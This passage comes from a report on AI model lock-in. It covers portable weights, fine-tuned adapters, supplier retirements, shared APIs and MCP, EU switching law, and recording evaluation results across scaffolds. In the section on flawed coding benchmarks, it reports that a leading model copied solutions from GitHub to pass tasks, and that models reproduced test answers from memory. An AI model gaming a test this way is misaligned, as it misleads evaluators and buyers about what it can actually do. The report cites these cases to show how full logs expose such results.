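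| | Closed model | Rented open-weight model | Open-weight model on own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Never had them | Can download them from the developer | Has a copy |
| Fine-tuned weights | Usually loses them | Keeps them if it downloaded them in time | Has a copy |
| Training examples | Keeps its own copy | Keeps its own copy | Keeps them |
| Prompts | Keeps the text, but must adapt it to another model | Keeps the text, which suits the same model elsewhere | Keeps them |
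| Stored conversations | Loses any that only the supplier held | Loses any that only the host held | Keeps them |
| Links to the order system | May have to rebuild them | Can mostly reuse them if the next host has the same interface | Keeps them |

The shop that rents can leave its supplier most cheaply because other companies host the same model, though it would have to check that the new host runs it properly. The shop with its own machines doesn't depend on anyone else's servers, but it has to pay for chips and engineers. An open file format helps both, but not the shop that uses a closed model, which may still have the best model of the three.

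### Who can take a fine-tuned model away?

Most fine-tuning services use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. Take a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Instead of changing its 16.8 million numbers, LoRA trains a tall matrix B with 32 columns and a wide matrix A with 32 rows. Leaving out a scaling factor, the engine then uses

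*W + B × A*

B and A together hold 262,144 numbers, about 1.6% as many as W. A whole adapter often takes up only a few hundred megabytes, according to Stanford RCpedia's guide for researchers, *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025).

An adapter is useless without the weights it modifies, so OpenAI's customers couldn't use their adapters even if OpenAI gave them out in a fully documented format. OpenAI provides neither the adapters nor the weights, and customers can only call the tuned model on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI does promise, in a privacy document that ConductAtlas tracks, that a tuned model is for that customer's use alone, but the customer loses access if OpenAI stops serving the model.

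Other suppliers' terms depend mostly on whether the underlying model is open:

| Service | What the customer gets after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | Access to the tuned model on OpenAI's servers |
| Google's Gemini | A model name and an address to send requests to |
| Open models tuned on Google Cloud | Safetensors files in the customer's own storage |
| Amazon's Nova | A model in storage that Amazon manages |
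| Open models tuned at Together AI | The adapter alone, or the whole model with the adapter merged in |

Google is the most useful comparison because it lets customers tune both open and closed models. A customer who tunes an open model such as Qwen or Llama may export the result and run it anywhere, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, which covers closed models, describes no weight files. Google has a portable format and the tools to write it, so the closed weights, rather than the file format, keep a tuned Gemini model on its servers.

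Amazon accepts open models that customers have tuned elsewhere, as AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* explains. AWS's *Import a SageMaker AI-trained Amazon Nova model* describes moving tuned files for Amazon's own Nova models from one Amazon service to another. The consultancy Info-Tech Research Group checked the documentation for Nova Forge, which lets customers train a Nova model more deeply, and found no way to export the weights. A large customer might still negotiate a way to export them.

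Some services that tune open models let customers download only part of the result. Thinking Machines' *Downloading Weights* describes a download that contains only the adapter and its settings, so the customer has to get the base model separately. The example download in Together AI's *Deploy a fine-tuned model* contains everything, but the weights are in a .bin file, which normally uses PyTorch's pickle format and is riskier than safetensors. A customer can convert that file to safetensors in a few minutes, so the right to download it matters far more than its format.

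### A tuned model with an end date

Stanford researchers tuned an open and a closed model on the same 98,000 examples to guess which of ten Reddit forums a post came from, then tested them on another 5,000 posts. Tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, from 41% to 78%, and the training cost less than $5. OpenAI's closed model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored 79% before tuning, slightly better than the tuned Qwen model, and 89% after. Training and testing it cost $85.

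OpenAI says it will shut down GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, along with all tuned versions of it. Nobody will then be able to repeat the closed half of the Stanford experiment, but anyone who kept the Qwen weights and the adapter can continue to use them. Customers won't be able to tune a newer OpenAI model instead, because OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting them from everyone else on 6 January 2027.

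The researchers still have their 98,000 examples, the most portable part of the project. Google accepts training examples in three layouts, including the pairs of prompts and answers that Together uses, so a short program can prepare the same data for another supplier. They might not need to tune at all, since a newer model could well reach 89% from a good prompt. A shop that has spent years collecting good replies to customers should therefore worry more about losing those examples than about losing a tuned model.

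### Customers of closed models have to move anyway

An office could keep using Word 97 for a decade, but a customer of a closed model can use it only until the supplier shuts it down. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and will shut it down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months later. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal concerns require less, but it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

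OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through both the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. Moving to a rival takes much the same work. In a hypothetical case, a customer would spend $40,000 on testing and rewriting to adopt its supplier's next model and $60,000 to adopt a competitor's. Leaving would normally cost $60,000 more than staying, but only $20,000 more when the current model is about to be retired, because the customer would then have to spend $40,000 even if it stayed. Frequent retirements are a nuisance, but they may weaken lock-in.

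They also show which ties a customer can avoid. OpenAI scheduled its store of reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026, along with Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents (models that carry out tasks with other software). It told customers to move their prompts into their own code. Customers who had always kept their prompts in their own code did not need to move them.

Conversations are harder to keep independent of a supplier. OpenAI's Assistants API, which stored conversations so that developers did not have to resend them with every request, closed on 26 August 2026 after a year's notice. OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended two newer OpenAI services as replacements, so the easiest move was to another OpenAI product. A customer can save the visible text of its conversations, but OpenAI and some other suppliers can return a model's reasoning in encrypted form. The customer can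 send this reasoning back with the next request but cannot use it with another company's model.

### Prompts, discounts and chips

A working prompt is often a record of past mistakes. The shop's prompt might contain forty rules, each added after the model did something wrong, such as promising a refund before checking the order. Some of those rules describe the shop's policy and suit any model, while others correct one model's habits. For example, an instruction to be brief that was written for a wordy model may make a terse one sound rude. The shop would have to test the rules to tell the two kinds apart, whatever the file format.

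Discounts can tie a customer to a supplier, much as they did with Microsoft Office. Cloud companies often charge less if a customer promises to spend a certain amount over several years. Suppose a customer has promised to spend $1 million a year and normally spends $200,000 of that on a model. If it moves the model elsewhere and can't spend the $200,000 on something else, it may have to pay the cloud company anyway. Switching to a rival that charged only $100,000 would then increase the customer's total bill.

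The shop with its own machines depends least on any model supplier but most on a chip maker. Engineers often compile a model, translating it into instructions for one type of chip, so that it runs faster. Nvidia's compiler, TensorRT, produces a file that by default works only on the type of chip and the version of TensorRT it was built for. Moving to another type of Nvidia chip means compiling again from the original weights file, which mostly takes time. Moving to AMD's chips also leaves the weights file unchanged, but the shop has to use different software and rewrite any routines its engineers wrote in CUDA, Nvidia's language.

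Most companies can avoid writing such routines by using engines like vLLM, which support chips from several manufacturers. But they still have to buy new hardware to switch chips, and a company that has just bought $500,000 of Nvidia servers will not replace them to save a little on electricity.

### Interfaces copied from OpenAI

A program sends requests to a model through an application programming interface (API), which fixes the names and layout of everything in the request. Suppliers lay out the same information differently. An instruction to answer in French might look like this in a layout that OpenAI made popular:

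```json
{"messages": [{"role": "system", "content": "Answer in French."}]}
```

In Google's own layout it would be:

```json
{"systemInstruction": {"parts": [{"text": "Answer in French."}]}}
```

A programmer can translate this instruction easily, but tool calls, images and partial answers need translating too. Many suppliers have spared their customers this work by copying OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions. Together AI, for instance, accepts requests in that layout, so a program written for OpenAI may need only a new server address, key and model name.

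These copies were unofficial, and their makers had to guess which details mattered. In January 2026 OpenAI and several partners published a specification, Open Responses, derived from OpenAI's newer Responses API. It covers messages, tool calls and reasoning, and distinguishes tools the supplier runs from tools the customer runs, according to InfoQ's *Open Responses Specification Enables Unified Agentic LLM Workflows* (2026). Open Responses is meant to require only "minimal translation work" between suppliers, so switching may still take some.

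Willison (2026), in *Open Responses*, called the specification the standardisation effort he had "most wanted", although he had hoped for one based on Chat Completions because so many products had already copied it. He noted that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models, was a launch partner, which should make the specification usable with almost all of them.

OpenAI also benefits if Open Responses spreads, because competitors will have to adapt to OpenAI's design, as The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* points out. The article lists Vercel, Hugging Face, LM Studio, Ollama and vLLM as early supporters, which mainly run other companies' models or provide access to them. Google and Anthropic, whose customers OpenAI would most like to win, are not on the list. Open Responses can still be useful to a customer that wants to leave OpenAI,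 because an intermediary can translate for suppliers that do not support it.

### Connecting tools once

The three shops also need to connect their models to the order system. Without a common method, a company with five AI programs and twenty business systems could need 100 links. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, reduces that to 25 pieces of software. Each business system gets a small program, called a server, that lists what the system can do and what information each action requires. Each AI program gets code that reads these lists. A server for the shop's order system might offer a tool called find_order that takes an order number and returns a delivery date.

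MCP is fairly close to an AI equivalent of the open macro standard that Devoteam suggested for office software. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all support it, and its programming kits had 97 million monthly downloads by its first anniversary, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) project. Automated systems download the same software repeatedly, so the number of developers is much smaller. The support from Anthropic's main rivals is better evidence that a shop's tool servers would still work if it changed models.

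On 9 December 2025, Anthropic transferred ownership of MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation to which OpenAI and the payments company Block also contributed projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Another 97 organisations have since joined, and David Nalley chairs the governing board. As with safetensors, day-to-day control changed less than ownership did. Anthropic wrote that the protocol's governance would "remain unchanged", with the existing maintainers still making the technical decisions.

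MCP standardises the connection but not the model's behaviour. One model may call find_order whenever a customer mentions a parcel, while another asks for the order number first, or fails to. If it switched models, the shop would have to rewrite the tool's description and test it again, but it would not have to rewrite the server.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so it switched both models off for everyone.

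The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to customers the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). No standard for weights could have helped customers during those nineteen days, because they had never held the weights.

Customers could easily switch to Claude Opus 4.8, a less powerful model that Anthropic still offered. Most programs probably needed only a different model name and some testing. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 just three days before the order, so few businesses can have built much on it. The same order against a model that customers had used for a year would have done much more harm.

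A rival's newest model might not have been a safe alternative, since the government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A customer already running open weights on its own machines would not have been affected, because a supplier cannot switch off a file on someone else's computer. A government could still forbid people to use the file or stop the developer from releasing the next version.

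Businesses will find it hard to plan for another such order. Alan Rozenshtein argues in Lawfare that the US has enormous power over advanced models but no coherent legal framework for when to use it, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal, *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). A sensible precaution is to keep a second model tested and ready, preferably from a different supplier, though that costs money every month for an event that may never happen.

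### Do customers switch between models?

OpenRouter offers some of the best public evidence on switching, because its customers can reach many suppliers' models through one account and one interface. They can move to another model in a few seconds, so if they stay with an expensive one, the interface can't be the reason.

According to MIT Sloan, Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models processed nearly 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter in 2025, although open models achieved about 90% of closed models' performance when released and cost 87% less to run. Nagle and Yue estimate that customers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion that year by switching from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and at least as good. They suggest that switching costs, brand loyalty or a lack of information may explain why customers didn't switch.

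Another possible explanation is that the closed models were better than their scores. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that public benchmarks miss many of the most impressive improvements in the leading closed models. For example, a benchmark of short questions may not show which model can complete a long coding task. If customers noticed such differences, they were paying for quality and were free to leave. The $24.8 billion figure would then greatly overestimate what lock-in cost them.

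Later figures also make permanent lock-in look less likely. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by Tunguz, reports that by mid-2026 open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that could be classified as open or closed. Tunguz is a venture capitalist, but the figures come from OpenRouter's traffic rather than a survey of investors' companies. Much of the usage evidently moved to open models in about a year, once they were good enough.

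A model's share of tokens can differ greatly from its share of spending, however. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability. If that ratio held for all purchases on OpenRouter, open models' 69.1% of tokens would account for only about 18% of spending. A few large users sending bulk work to cheap models could also change the token totals substantially, even if everyone else kept using the same models.

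Many customers use more than one model. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that this was common among apps on OpenRouter, and that some new models mainly took users from competitors while others mostly attracted new users. Demirer and colleagues, who had data from Microsoft's Azure cloud as well as OpenRouter, found that a growing share of firms used several models but that most did the bulk of their work with one. They interpret this as firms experimenting rather than relying on several models permanently.

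A firm that tries a rival and goes back may be locked in or may have preferred the first model, and these studies can't distinguish the two. Demirer and colleagues do report frequent changes among the leading models and the companies that make them. Microsoft Office never faced such frequent changes in the years for which regulators have figures. AI customers therefore seem considerably freer to move than Office customers were, at least on services built for switching. A bank with hundreds of tested prompts and a three-year contract probably moves much more slowly than an app on OpenRouter.

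### What the EU requires

Since 12 September 2025, Chapter VI of the European Union's Data Act has set rules for leaving a supplier of "data processing services", which in practice means cloud services, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). A supplier may require no more than two months' notice before a customer starts to leave. The supplier then normally has 30 days to help complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible, and must give the customer at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may not charge for the switch itself or for transferring the data out.

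The technical duties depend on the service. A company that rents out basic computing power must take reasonable steps to help customers get equivalent results elsewhere. Suppliers of finished software must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common, machine-readable format.

The Act plainly covers a shop that rents cloud machines to run open weights. Its definition of a data processing service does not mention AI models, but it is broad enough that a service for calling one over the internet could well qualify. Even then, customers would be entitled only to the data they put in and the data their use produced, not to the weights. A shop that uses a closed model could therefore probably demand its training examples, stored prompts and past conversations. The Act excludes a supplier's intellectual property and trade secrets, and the weights of a closed model are probably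 both.

A tuned adapter is a harder case. It would not exist without the customer's examples, but the supplier made it with its own software and could argue that it reveals something about the secret weights. The law doesn't clearly settle who is right. Even if the customer won, it would get only a small file that doesn't work without the supplier's model.

The EU may soon loosen these rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments it describes as technical changes that keep the law's original aims (European Commission, 2025). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the package would lighten switching duties for custom-made services other than basic computing infrastructure. A supplier might argue that a model tuned for one customer is custom-made. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* notes that the package also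 includes exemptions for small businesses. A draft opinion from the European Parliament (2026) accepted some relief for small suppliers but warned that broad exemptions could weaken customers' rights to move. In late June 2026 the Council and Parliament were still working out their positions.

According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the proposal would also state explicitly that suppliers may charge a proportionate penalty when a customer ends a fixed-term contract early. The current Act mentions such penalties only in its introductory notes. A shop that had committed to three years of spending could then move all its data for free and still owe its old supplier a penalty for leaving early.

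## Would a common format for evaluation results make it easier to switch models?

An online shop that rents a closed model needs to know how well a rival's model would answer its customers before it can judge whether switching is worthwhile. Public test scores give a rough idea, but no public test contains the shop's emails, refund policy or order system, so the shop has to test both models on its own work.

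Suppose it tries both on 200 old emails. The current model answers 172 acceptably and the rival answers 180, a gain of four percentage points. How much that means depends on which emails each model got wrong:

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Emails only the rival answered well | 8 | 14 |
| Emails only the current model answered well | 0 | 6 |
| Chance of so uneven a split if the models are equally good | under 1% | about 12% |

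With eight gains and no losses, the rival is very probably better at emails like these, but with 14 gains and six losses, the difference could easily be luck. Both cases give the same totals, so a shop that kept only the totals couldn't tell which had happened.

### What an evaluator has to record

Scores are only one of the artefacts of an evaluation. To repeat its test on another model, the shop needs all of these:

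| Artefact | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Questions and their version | Someone adds harder emails, and the next model looks worse |
| Exact prompt | A small change in wording looks like a change in the model |
| Sampling settings and reasoning effort | One model gets longer to think than the other |
| Tools | Only one model can look up orders |
| Number of attempts | A model that solves a task half the time scores 50% on one attempt, but 87.5% if the best of three counts |
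| Raw outputs | Nobody can check a disputed mark |
| Scorer | A stricter marker looks like a worse model |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, also tells evaluators to record the model's version, its host and the version of the testing code. Many evaluators use another language model as the scorer, and the guidance recommends keeping its output too. Suppliers retire scorers as they do other models. An organization that has kept the tested model's raw outputs can rescore them with a new scorer, but otherwise it has to run the tests again.

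A prompt that suits the shop's current model may make the rival look worse than it is. The network advises evaluators to adjust prompts on one set of questions and report scores on another. The shop could use 150 emails to adapt the prompt to the rival and compare the models on the remaining 50, though a test that small would be better with more emails.

### An example record

Every Eval Ever is a shared format for evaluation results, which a coalition of researchers launched in February 2026. This shortened record comes from EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore*:

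```json
{
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Arcadia Impact",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "inspect_ai", "version": "0.3.87"},
  "model_info": {"id": "grok/grok-2-1212"},
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "GAIA",
    "metric_config": {"lower_is_better": false},
    "score_details": {"score": 0.0385}
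  }]
}
```

When Arcadia Impact, a third party, ran xAI's Grok 2 on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, the model got 3.85% right. The "lower_is_better" line matters because a score of 0.31 would be poor on a coding test but might be good on a test that counts offensive answers.

The score of 1/26 could mean one task out of 26 or ten out of 260, and the second would be much stronger evidence. The format has optional fields for the number of questions, the sampling settings, and a second file with each question's prompt, answer and score.

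### Three scores for one LLaMA model

In 2023 Hugging Face ran a public ranking of open models. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face ran the test with three programs, one from MMLU's creators, one from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, and HELM from Stanford. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the results:

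| Model | Original program | HELM | EleutherAI's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA beat Falcon in two evaluation programs and lost in the third. The prompts differed slightly, such as in whether the word "Choices" came before the answers, but the scoring differed more. Suppose the right answer is A, and the model's most likely next words are "The" at 30%, "A" at 20% and "C" at 10%. The original program compared only the probabilities of the four answer letters, so it would mark the model right. HELM scored the word the model wrote, "The", so it would mark the model wrong.

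EleutherAI's program calculated the probability of each full answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, then compared the answers. If every token has a probability of 50%, a four-token answer gets about 6% and an eight-token answer about 0.4%. Unless the program corrects for length, the model can lose marks because the right answer is long.

Volunteers later changed EleutherAI's program to match the original. A good record would have exposed the difference sooner, but changing the score from 48.8 to 63.6 still required running the test again.

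Some scores can be converted without rerunning the evaluation. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text. Programs add up the model's errors, divide by the length of the text and raise *e* to the result. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-2-7B scores 5.47 if the program counts length in tokens and 8.79 if it counts words, although the total error is the same. Anyone who knows that the text has about 1.28 tokens per word can calculate one score from the other.

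Prompt wording now matters less on simple tests. In December 2025 the research group Epoch AI compared four programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions, and found that they used different prompts and default settings. When it tried various prompts and settings on gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* attributes differences of that size to chance.

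### When an agent's software changes the score

The software around the model, called the scaffold, matters much more for agents. It gives the model its tools, runs its commands and decides how much of the earlier work the model sees at each step. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Each problem is a real bug report, and the model has to change the program's code so that it passes hidden tests.

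| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | **55.0%** | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | **59.0%** | 60.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | **65.5%** |

The minimal scaffold did not retry failed commands, while the full one checked the model's work at every step and could undo mistakes. Switching scaffolds changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models on the same scaffold changed the score by only 2.5 to 5. A different model scored highest on each scaffold.

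Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar scores and deliberately made the scaffolds very different, which favours a large scaffold effect. With 100 problems and two runs of each, some changes in the ranking could also be due to chance. But others have found large effects too. According to Epoch AI, changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. On Terminal-Bench, where models work at a command line, *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) reports differences of 20 points or more for Claude Opus 4.6.

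A newer study, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), found much smaller differences between scaffolds. It ran three open-weight models with three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM and Kimi solved at least 95% of the tasks with every scaffold, so they had little room to improve. The scaffold could still greatly change the cost to a buyer, since Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

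How much the scaffold affects model rankings seems to depend on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agreed across scaffolds. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research, but 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a web-browsing test. The 0.15 figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.58.

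A company that wants to switch models can overlook a good alternative because of the scaffold it uses for testing. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models. A company whose agent software was built around one supplier's model may therefore underrate every rival it tries. Testing a rival in the existing software shows how well it would perform if the company changed only the model. To learn how well it could perform if the company also rebuilt the software, the company needs a second test with a scaffold that suits the rival.

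### Who controls the formats?

None of the main efforts is a formal standard, and they cover different parts of the job:

| Effort | What it provides | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | A program for running evaluations, with detailed logs | UK AI Security Institute |
| LM Evaluation Harness | Shared code for running many tests | EleutherAI |
| HELM | Shared tests and prompts, with its own output files | Stanford |
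| Every Eval Ever | A format for results from any program | EvalEval Coalition |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Advice on designing, running and reporting tests | NIST |

An Inspect log can hold the prompts, tools, software versions and whole conversations behind a score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs its evaluations on Inspect, according to its parent agency NIST's work on cheating. HELM splits similar information across several files. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that HELM's 2024 MMLU tests used the same prompts for every model except Claude, and that all the prompts and answers were published.

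NIST released its voluntary advice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, as a first draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The international network built on that draft in July.

Every Eval Ever converts results from Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's program, and from public leaderboards, into one layout, but does not run tests itself. Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI host the coalition behind it, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Introducing Evaluation Cards*. Anyone may propose changes to the format, but core maintainers make the final decision. The database is on Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy, but this is a small risk for users who keep copies, since the records are plain text.

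Adoption has begun outside research. Drupal, an open-source project for building websites, has a proposal to store its AI test results in the format. But the format is new, and reviewers in the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* were still asking whether two runs with different settings should share an identifier. It also competes with OpenEval, which organises its records around individual questions.

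By May 2026 the Every Eval Ever database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 tests, with results from 31 reporting formats. But 98% of its rows either did not name the service that ran the model or marked it as unknown. Most rows came through alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, and papers often leave out such details. Batzner and colleagues made few fields compulsory so that they could include older results. This was sensible for an archive, but it also lets a supplier publish a valid record that leaves out most of what a buyer needs to repeat the test.

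Complete records are far more useful than average scores. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM tests and compared the results question by question, which revealed causes of discrepancies that average scores would not have shown. In one test, the old and new runs had no questions in common because a change in the data software had reordered the list from which HELM picked them. In another, a model called Pythia had scored zero in the official results because its recorded answers were blank.

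A common format would save a shop only a little work on its own tests, because writing good questions and marking rules takes most of the time. A programmer could probably convert the results in a day or two. The shop would also need these tests anyway when its supplier retired a model. The format helps more when a buyer wants to use other people's results to decide which models to test.

### Comparable scores from a flawed test

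Even perfectly recorded scores can measure the wrong thing. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Engineers had reviewed 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because an OpenAI model often failed them, and found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). One problem's tests required a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

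OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the problems or their official solutions from memory. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the test "Flawed". Passing the test also does not prove that the code is good. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research group METR had four maintainers of projects in the test review AI-written code changes, and they would have rejected many that had passed.

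OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). In October Dan and colleagues released a second version, which repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. Many repairs changed only the files used for grading. The best system then solved 99.4% of the remaining tasks, so the full test no longer separates the strongest models. Scores from the two versions can't be compared, but readers can see this from a record only if it includes the version.

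Full logs can help expose a bad result. During the repairs, one leading model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. After the engineers blocked the site, it solved only 237 of those tasks. A table of scores alone would have made the model look very capable, but the log of its commands showed where it got the answers.

### Keeping the questions private

The most complete record of an evaluation includes the questions, but publishing them can spoil the test. Developers train models on text from the web, so a later model may have seen the answers. OpenAI suggests protecting test files with passwords or adding a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that keeps a file out of training only if developers search for it and exclude the file.

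Private questions are safer. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. The shop's test is already private and has to stay private because the emails contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. Sharing full logs would expose these details too.

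A public record format can still work with private questions. Every Eval Ever keeps the individual questions and answers in a separate file, so the shop could publish its settings and overall score without the emails. The public record can include a checksum, a short code that is computed from the private file and changes if anyone edits that file. An auditor who later sees the file in confidence can use the checksum to check whether it is the one behind the published score. Everyone else has to take the shop's or the auditor's word that the questions were fair.

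Testing a hosted model also means sending the questions to its host. Epoch AI notes that a developer's own service often has weaker data protection than other hosts, so evaluators may avoid it for private tests. The shop can test an open-weight model on its own machines without sharing the emails. For a closed model, it should first remove the customers' details and check whether the supplier may keep the emails or train on them.

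## What rules would keep a model-format standard from serving one company?

Office Open XML and ODF both had published specifications and ISO's approval, yet customers who wanted good results still had to choose between Word and OpenOffice.org. A standard for model files could end the same way. The faults in the document standards suggest six rules that a standards body or a buyer could check before accepting a model format:

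| What went wrong with documents | Rule for a model format |
|---|---|
| Few programs besides Word and OpenOffice.org handled the new formats well | At least two unrelated programs already work |
| Nobody had written a complete test for either standard | Anyone can run a public test suite |
| Microsoft alone decides what Office writes | No company controls changes by itself |
| Excel and OpenOffice.org marked formulas with different prefixes | Suppliers register their additions |
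| Lawyers found gaps in Microsoft's patent promise | Patent terms cover every program and later versions |
| Word saves Transitional files unless users choose otherwise | Default settings produce standard files |

### Running code

Shah and Kesan, whose research the US National Science Foundation funded, want governments to insist on "running code", meaning "multiple independent interoperable implementations" of a standard, though they don't say how many.

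If only one program reads a format, its mistakes become part of the format. Suppose a specification stores each matrix row by row, but the only program reads and writes it column by column. Files made with that program will work, so nobody notices the mistake until another developer follows the specification and gets a different matrix. By then there may be thousands of files, and the new developer has to copy the mistake to read them. If the standards body had asked for a second program before approval, the mistake would have shown up in the first file the two programs exchanged.

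The programs have to be independent for this to work. Ollama, LM Studio and Jan count as one because they share llama.cpp's engine.

In *Running code as part of an open standards policy*, Shah and Kesan (2009) argue that the Massachusetts policy on document formats failed because it lacked running code. With several good ODF programs to choose from, the state would at least have had less reason to accept Microsoft's format two years later.

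Two programs are a minimum, though, and don't guarantee that a third will be compatible. Two programs may each exchange files with a third and still fail to exchange them with each other, so a thorough tester has to try every pair. Four programs make six pairs, and ten make 45. A shared test suite reduces this work because each developer can check a program against the suite instead of against every other program.

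### Test suites and extensions

Conformance tests can prove that a program violates a standard, but not that it fully complies. They are also expensive to write. Shah and Kesan report that researchers at the University of Central Florida spent more than 300 hours on an ODF test suite that still left out spreadsheets. A supplier has little reason to pay for work that helps its rivals just as much, so Shah and Kesan want governments to fund or write the tests. NIST, for example, helped produce thousands of tests for XML.

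Without a test suite, people tend to rely on suppliers' claims about their own products. In May 2025 a Microsoft representative told OASIS that Microsoft 365 had implemented ODF 1.4, and listed the conformance clauses it followed (Hellstern (2025), in *Statement of Use from Microsoft*). Such a list is better than a general promise of support because critics can check each clause, but it is still only the supplier's claim.

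Suppliers also need room to add features, or they will ignore the standard. Microsoft (2008) argued that suppliers should document where they depart from a specification, so that others can decide how to respond. That helps, but the largest supplier still makes its changes before others can respond to them.

A register could change the order by requiring a supplier to document an addition before shipping it. The entry for GGUF's Q4_0 number type might look like this:

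```
name:     Q4_0
size:     18 bytes for 32 weights
unpack:   (stored number - 8) × scale
example:  stored 11, scale 0.02, weight 0.06
patents:  link to the owner's terms
```

The example line matters most, because a developer can use it to test new code immediately.

Model formats need a stricter extension rule than document formats do. A word processor can skip an addition it doesn't recognise, such as a reaction to a comment, and the document stays readable. An engine that skips a matrix has a broken model, so it should stop with an error message when a file uses a number type it doesn't recognise.

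### Control and defaults

A company that controls changes to a format can finish its own software before rivals see the new text. A standards body could prevent this by giving no company a majority of the votes and by delaying each change until two unrelated programs support it.

Voting rules alone may not keep a model-format standard from serving one company. Egyedi writes in *To Select or Not?* (2012) that formal rules on participation seem to make little difference when large companies drive the work. Anyone judging a model format should also ask who employs the people who maintain it.

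Defaults are easier to check. A tester can install the program, save a new file without changing any settings, and run that file through the test suite. Word would fail this test for Strict, although it can write Strict files if the user selects that format.

### Microsoft's patent promise

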